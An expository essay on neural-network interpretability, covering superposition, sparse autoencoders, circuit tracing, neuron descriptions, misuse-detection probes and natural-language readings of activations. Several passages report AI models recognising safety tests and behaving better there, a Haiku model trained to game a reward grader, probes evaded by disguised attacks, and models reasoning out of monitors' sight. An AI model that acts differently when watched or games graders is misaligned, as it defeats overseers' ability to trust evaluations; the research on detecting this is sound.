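A network often represents a feature, a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. A layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has units, so a layer with 4,096 units has room for 4,096. A language model seems to need many more features than that, since it can discuss thousands of cities, people and programming commands. According to the theory of superposition, it stores the extra features by letting their directions overlap.

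Suppose a layer has two units and three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later ReLU unit multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU removes the two false readings:

| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
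|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present at a time and badly when several are. If each of three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together half the time. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare.

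*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks that learned to store more features than they had dimensions. The networks had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. They stored more than two when the features were rare, but kept only the two most important when the features were common, much as principal component analysis would.

Higher dimensions offer far more room. If someone picks N directions at random in n dimensions, a standard bound implies that every pair can have a cosine similarity between −ε and ε as long as N is below about

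e^(nε²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions and an overlap limit of 0.1, this gives about 28,000 directions. Raising the limit to 0.15 gives about ten billion. Each overlap adds a small error to the readings, and these errors build up when many features are active at once.

If a layer works like this, interpreting its units one at a time will fail. In the example, the first unit responds to all three features, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Principal components don't help much either. Two units have at most two components, so at least one feature won't have its own. And if A, B and C are equally common and occur one at a time, the variance is the same in every direction, so it gives no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. Rotating the axes, as Rosenberg did with the vowels, still leaves only two axes for three features.

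A polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such units can arise. In the simplest, a layer has no more features than units, and the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the units. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both units respond to both features, and a rotation would separate them.

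### Learning a larger set of directions

The usual response to superposition is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations h of one layer and produces a longer list f, with one entry for each feature, then uses f to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and in the simplest designs has length 1. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

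The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that discourages having many features active. Designs such as TopK instead limit the number of active features directly.

The penalty can help an autoencoder learn directions that principal component analysis misses. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with the directions A, B and C can rebuild any input that contains a single feature by using one direction with an activation of 1. An autoencoder that used the two axes and their opposites could also rebuild every input exactly, but B would require 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, raising the penalty from λ to 1.37λ. The penalty also means that perfect reconstruction never minimizes the loss. For one feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2, which is slightly too small.

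The early results were impressive. Cammarata argues against the whole approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, but recalls how unpromising neurons looked in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median feature from an autoencoder scored 12. A year later Anthropic applied the method to its commercial model Claude Sonnet and found features for millions of concepts, according to a summary in *i am the golden gate bridge*. Many of these features responded to the same thing in different languages and in both text and pictures. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to others connected with San Francisco.

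High scores of this kind are weaker evidence than they first seemed, since autoencoders trained on random networks can get them too. The features also leave out some of what the model computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of all the model's MLPs together. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%.

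Nobody can assume that the missing fifth is noise. In the XOR network, the component with only 7% of the variance determined the answer.

Features can also have the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. Larger transcoders, which have lower error, seemed to split such features further, making each one less general.

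In a related fault, called absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover, and the general feature does not activate for them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. This can lower the loss. Suppose "American city" and "New York" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a sentence about New York contains both. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder then has a New York feature that includes being an American city, and an American city feature that does not activate for New York.

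Autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. This happens because an autoencoder can reach a low loss without finding the true directions, as the tests with planted features showed. An analyst who has only one autoencoder cannot tell which of its features another run would have found.

### Following one answer through the model

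A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. The method in *Circuit Tracing* is an attempt to connect the features, one prompt at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. In the 18-layer model, this replacement alone chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. For each prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed, as "error nodes", and fix the attention at the values it had in the original model. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do so even if the features were wrong, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

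With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is simple to calculate. If the earlier feature has activation a and the connection between them has weight w, it contributes

a · w

to the later feature's total. Drawing an arrow for each contribution gives an attribution graph. It may have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important, and researchers group similar features by hand. Finally they change the features in the original model to see whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

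*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The other led more directly from Dallas to "Austin", as expected if the model had memorised a link between the two cities. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

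Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break changed the ending, but suppressing them at other positions had no effect. This is good evidence of planning in that poem. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they tried.

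Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to measure precisely. The estimate rests on their own judgement of their results, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason for the failures is that the method holds attention fixed and so doesn't explain it. In a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The model looks back at "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. Researchers already understood this mechanism in smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards in this case.

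The graphs also become less accurate the further researchers follow them. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects in the copy and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. Graphs simple enough to read also leave a lot out. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no error nodes contributed. Cutting it to 27 nodes reduced the score to 0.58.

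Later work has started to fill the gap for attention. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces what determines where three models attend in sentences about Mary and John. It finds that the circuit for this much-studied task changes with the structure of the prompt, although the prompts fall into a small number of groups. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that each group uses a different algorithm. But someone who has explained how a model processes one sentence still has to check whether the explanation applies to others.

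### Bible verses and the number 9.11

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B without using an autoencoder. They first collected statistics on what activates each neuron. As with autoencoder features, a language model then wrote the descriptions from passages that activated the neuron, but they trained this model specifically for the task. By automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

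Transluce used them in an interface that shows which neurons are active while the model answers a question. Llama had said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, a common mistake among language models at the time. Some of the active neurons were for dates, including September 11, and others were for Bible verses. This suggested a reason for the mistake, because September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

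The statistical reply is most persuasive here, because simple statistics on each column of the activation matrix led to a surprising hypothesis about a real mistake, and an intervention supported it. The hypothesis also predicts that suppressing the same neurons should help with 3.12 and 3.7, where verse order and numerical order disagree, but should make little difference to 3.2 and 3.7, where they agree. If it helped equally with both, or if suppressing unrelated neurons worked just as well, the Bible would be the wrong explanation.

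Even if those tests succeeded, they would show that neurons for verses and dates push the model towards the wrong answer, but not how it compares two numbers when those neurons are inactive.

The descriptions are also uncertain. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives two automatic descriptions of one sparse-autoencoder feature from the same Llama model. One language model described it as "lists and sequences", and another as references to Bible verses. Both descriptions could fit the passages the models were shown. A researcher investigating the 9.11 mistake would notice the feature if its label mentioned Bible verses, but would probably overlook it if the label were "lists and sequences".

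### Were the neurons readable all along?

Transluce's neuron descriptions should have been of little use if superposition were as severe as many researchers believed. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more neurons than it does sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Ameisen and colleagues had found in 2025 that transcoders beat neurons on every measure they used, but they had selected neurons by activity, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by estimated effect on the output. This may account for much of the difference.

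Cammarata went further in October, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata had helped to find its best-known example, a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. The original interpretation was that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses the combination. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost wholly unintelligible, which turned out to be due to faults in the network's design. After standard improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

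Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks stood for broader categories, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in this kind of model can take strongly negative as well as strongly positive values, so Cammarata counts the two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, around 7% had two related functions, and between 2% and 4% were not yet understood. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

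Better tools and newer models may explain part of this change, but so may the standard for what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Watching it develop during training makes the connection clear, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two unrelated functions. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it. Because an ingenious person can connect almost any two topics, the 90% figure needs a test in which the judges do not know which groupings came from a real neuron.

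Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

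They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because a rough idea of the topic may be enough. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired, though only for strong activations. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions captured more than a list of the collected examples. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

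A reply came within weeks. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
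| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share in Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but someone would still have to read 286,000 neurons for every token. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens between experts. This may not be true of the model Tigges and colleagues used, which inneratom-ai had not yet checked.

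These numbers are consistent with Arora and colleagues' figure of 100 neurons, because keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact is a far stricter requirement than controlling one verb. They show that clear neurons would make one behaviour easier to explain, but would not make the whole model simple.

### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap suggest that earlier researchers, who mostly described what activates a neuron, should have looked at its output instead. Whatever activates it, a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation.

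One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about password cracking and about the Gospels. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John", for the program John the Ripper or for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would be called polysemantic. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John.

To interpret what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens translates activations into words by estimating how a small change at one layer would affect the words the model produces, averaged over many positions in many texts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. What a neuron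 added also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens's translation into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some text positions add enough noise to spoil the J-lens's average, and they offer an improved version. Because the J-lens translates everything into words, it may also be a poor guide to neurons whose function is hard to put into words, such as tracking position in a sentence.

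Interpretable neurons would not eliminate superposition from the model either. The 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of them can write in perpendicular directions. Unless many neurons are near-duplicates, their contributions must overlap there. The new evidence is therefore strongest against the claim that neurons are unreadable mixtures, which was the main reason for training autoencoders on them. It is much weaker against the idea that directions overlap, which may still describe how layers pass information to each other.

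### From labels to explanations

If Cammarata is right and researchers can soon label every neuron correctly, they would refute Robinson's prediction that most hidden units would be impossible to interpret, and they could answer Green's question about unit 123. But they would still not have explained why a model gave a particular answer.

In a multiple-choice example from *Circuit Tracing*, Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph had clear labels and showed that a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" was active on the right option and led to the answer "B". But it did not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these features mattered, but the researchers could only guess how they directed the model's attention to the right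 letter.

Labels can also be wrong in ways that matter. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented totals ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover the mistake because they had run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No complete list of inputs exists for features about refusing requests, and they expect the confusion there to be worse.

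An explanation also has to include the connections between neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and the earlier neuron in any pair might affect the later one. Most of these effects will be negligible for any given answer, but the labels don't show which. Arora and colleagues could narrow subject-verb agreement down to 100 neurons because they had chosen one behaviour and measured each neuron's effect on it.

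*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire papers, proposes that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than one could learn by reading the prompt. Knowing that a neuron for Colorado is active on a passage about Colorado does not meet this standard, but knowing that the model planned "rabbit" does, since nobody could have learned that from the first line of the poem. testingthewaters also asks how accurate neuron descriptions remain on nonsense, newly invented patterns and malicious requests. Circuit tracing had already failed on a prompt of this kind, a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply, but almost everything in the graph before that point was an error node, so Ameisen and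 colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

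## Can readings of hidden layers be useful before they are understood?

A reading can be used to detect a behaviour if it reliably accompanies that behaviour, even if it doesn't cause it. Watching the features that were active just before Haiku's refusal could have given advance warning of it, without any knowledge of what activated them. Similarly, the unused third unit in the XOR network detects x1 perfectly, although it doesn't explain any of the network's answers.

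A detector can be useful before it is understood if the relation it relies on also holds on inputs unlike those used to build it. Grass bordered the road wherever Pomerleau trained his network, but not at the bridge. Some of the probes Klein tested would seem to detect good service as long as reviewers' opinions of food and service agreed, but they would be less reliable for a restaurant with good food and rude waiters. An explanation can help people predict failures like these. Without one, people have to look for failures by testing the detector on many kinds of input.

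### Probes in deployed models

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company could instead check every request with a second language model, but this might double its costs. A probe uses activations that the first model already calculates, and the best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

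Long prompts caused the most trouble. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but the tests included requests that the researchers had combined with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
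| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The first probe misses attacks in long prompts because it averages scores over all the tokens. Suppose it flags any prompt whose average score is above 0, and an attack has 50 tokens that score 2 each, while all other tokens in the prompt score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. The second probe raises false alarms on long prompts, probably because a long enough prompt nearly always contains a few high-scoring tokens by chance. Looking for a high-scoring stretch of ten tokens largely avoids both problems.

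Kramár and colleagues selected the third probe for further tests. It flags only 0.7% of short prompts that aren't attacks, but most of its alarms are false because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million short prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 7,000 of the other 999,900 prompts. Only 91 of its roughly 7,090 alarms, or 1.3%, would be real. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, 57% of its alarms would be real.

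A second check can help a great deal. If Gemini Flash checked only the prompts flagged by the probe, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 84 real attacks and 21 false alarms would remain. The improvement would be smaller in practice, since the two detectors probably misclassify some of the same prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash checks the remaining 8% or so. It made fewer errors overall than the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large.

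Google has since put probes based on this work into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues also cite two studies by Anthropic researchers, from 2025 and 2026, which found that probes are a promising way to detect misuse and take little compute. None of the methods is close to secure against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, and Flash missed 21%.

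### Do sparse autoencoders make better detectors?

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, a probe built on their features should have an advantage when examples are scarce, labels are unreliable or the inputs change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones on some datasets. But adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods, then choosing the most promising method for each dataset, did not consistently improve the results.

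Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new kinds of request. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on these, while probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its test did not include anything like Gemini's very long prompts, on which a linear probe failed almost completely, so the near-perfect result depends on which kinds of new data were tested.

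*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's more general change of direction by December 2025, away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure whether they have helped. One of its examples comes from Anthropic, where researchers suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team calculated the difference between the model's activations on prompts that suggested a test and on similar prompts that didn't, then subtracted this difference while the model ran. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

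The method needs only two averages and a subtraction, and using it did not require knowing how Sonnet recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that this simple method had been more effective than complex ones.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only a property that someone has already thought to look for. Investigators often don't know what to look for, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

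One way to read activations is to train a language model on questions about them with known answers. *LatentQA* does this by pairing activations with questions and answers. If hidden instructions tell a model to talk like a pirate, for instance, the researchers know the right answer to a question about how it will talk. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) describes a later version, called an Activation Oracle, which also learns from yes-or-no questions and from predicting the words before or after an activation. These methods can train only on cases where somebody knows the answer.

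Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without known answers. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

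‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to the smallest errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the main difference from a sparse autoencoder is the use of English in place of a learned dictionary of directions, so nobody has to label the features afterwards.

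The loss doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

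The descriptions have already helped solve a practical problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the answer began, as though the user were a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

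### Checking the sentences

In the Russian case, the training data confirmed the hypothesis. Researchers usually have no such record of what a model was representing, so they have to check the descriptions indirectly.

One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot poem experiment on Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

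Investigators can also check the descriptions against the text the model had read. A substantial share of the descriptions' statements about the text were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. The errors were usually related to the text's subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a historical source that the passage did not mention. Statements were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Investigators cannot use this check on statements about the model's reasoning, which they most want to read.

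Researchers can test some descriptions of hidden layers by changing the situation and checking whether the descriptions change as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce these signs. The percentages count transcripts in which at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description indicating that the model recognised a test. They do not measure how strongly the model suspected one, and checking more tokens would probably have raised them.

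Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to do whatever the model believed an automatic grader would reward, which included adding chocolate to recipes. An AI investigator with the descriptions discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. With sparse autoencoders, it could see features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them. The descriptions were clearly useful here, though most attempts still failed.

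Accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence than these tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. In artificial tests with known answers, verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that the reconstructor needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French. This made reconstruction only slightly worse, so their system apparently relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

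Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that more training can make the descriptions less useful. Their tests on Qwen3-8B included working out when an author had lived and naming the technique behind an answer to a maths problem. Scores on these two tests rose early in training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true statements and penalising false ones in a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague and evasive.

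Their results also provide good evidence that the descriptions can add useful information. Qwen was usually better at judging a writer's age, historical period or native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to information that a model represents but reports poorly.

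### Is usefulness a test of understanding?

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year after DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned from fully explaining networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also says the need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming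 harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Some researchers would say that practical success is the right test of understanding, and the history of sparse autoencoders supports them. Low reconstruction error and high interpretability scores looked like signs of understanding until partly random autoencoders achieved nearly the same results. A practical test, such as finding a motive planted in a model, is much harder to pass by accident.

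But a reading can be useful without explaining the network. Gemini is itself a network that many people find useful, and nobody thinks its usefulness explains how it works. Roger Bridgman likewise defended the unreadable table only as useful. The black box criticism also applies to the new translators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser "fundamentally a black box", because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement, and the verbaliser might add inferences of its own.

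Understanding hidden layers would let people predict some of a probe's failures without testing. Anyone who knew the averaging probe's formula could have predicted that it would miss attacks in very long prompts. Nobody can yet make this kind of prediction about Gemini's activations, such as which new kinds of attack will fail to produce the pattern a probe looks for.

The two views differ less when the practical task is to predict the effect of a change. DeepMind's team suggested, for example, predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of such changes no better than reading the transcript did. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.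 If so, a better way of reading them would not help, and researchers would have to change the prompt and run the model again.

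## If every number can be inspected, what is still hidden?

Researchers can run a language model on as many prompts as they like and record every number it computes. Some people conclude that calling such a network a black box is a mistake. Philosophers of science have mostly thought that this access leaves something out, but they disagree about what that is and how much it matters.

### The argument from access

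Suppose a neural network recommends against parole for a prisoner, who asks why. Anyone with the network's weights can write the decision out as a formula. It might start with the prisoner's age times 0.31 and continue for a billion more terms, all of which can be inspected.

On this view, the formula is long only because the network has learned a great deal. People find it unsatisfying because they want an explanation that is in ordinary language, free of arbitrary-looking numbers, short enough to hold in mind, and complete. No method of analysis could meet all these demands, since a few ordinary sentences can't contain everything in a billion terms.

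The demands do conflict, and researchers shouldn't be blamed for failing to meet them all. But the prisoner could drop most of them and still reasonably ask, for example, whether the network would have recommended release for someone with a different address. Anyone with access can change the address and run the network again. It is much harder to find out whether the network relies on something nobody has thought to change, like the grass beside Pomerleau's road. The formula contains the answer, but reading its terms one by one is unlikely to reveal it.

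### White boxes

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a well-known version of this argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They called AI systems "white boxes" and human brains black boxes. They wrote that someone who could observe and modify everything in a brain could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, because the phrase was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that someone who can use the weights has better control over a network than someone who can't, even if they have no idea how it works.

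For example, suppose the XOR network's second output weight is −1 instead of −2, so that the output y is 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. The squared error is y², and its slope with respect to that weight is 2·y·h2, which is 2 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training program lowers the weight by 0.2, to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. Repeating the step brings the output as close to 0 as needed. Nobody has to know that the second hidden unit detects when both inputs are on. Without these slopes, an engineer would have to change the weights by trial and error. Testing each weight of Llama 3.1 405B separately would take 405 billion runs, but backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs.

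So Pope's claim can be true even if nobody understands the network. The method also corrects only errors that somebody has noticed and can measure. For example, Pomerleau could have trained his network on bridges only after learning that bridges were a problem.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) was tired of arguing about the two terms and suggested that everyone stop using them. Byrnes hoped both sides could instead accept two facts. First, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and adjust the weights by the method just described, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Second, if the model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". Aircraft designers, by contrast, could probably explain fairly quickly why a plane tends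 to pitch left in unusually low air pressure.

The estimate of decades now looks too pessimistic for some prompts. But attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, which is too few to inspire much confidence that we understand the model.

### A claim made to two governments

In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent President Biden an open letter about AI, signed by Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, and the programmer John Carmack, among others. The letter noted that people who want safety rules for AI often mention its black-box nature, but claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models.

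The firm did not say which advances it meant. Anthropic's study of a one-layer model was one of the most encouraging results of that year, but the model was far smaller than any commercial one. In referring to open source, the firm may also have confused being able to inspect a model with understanding it.

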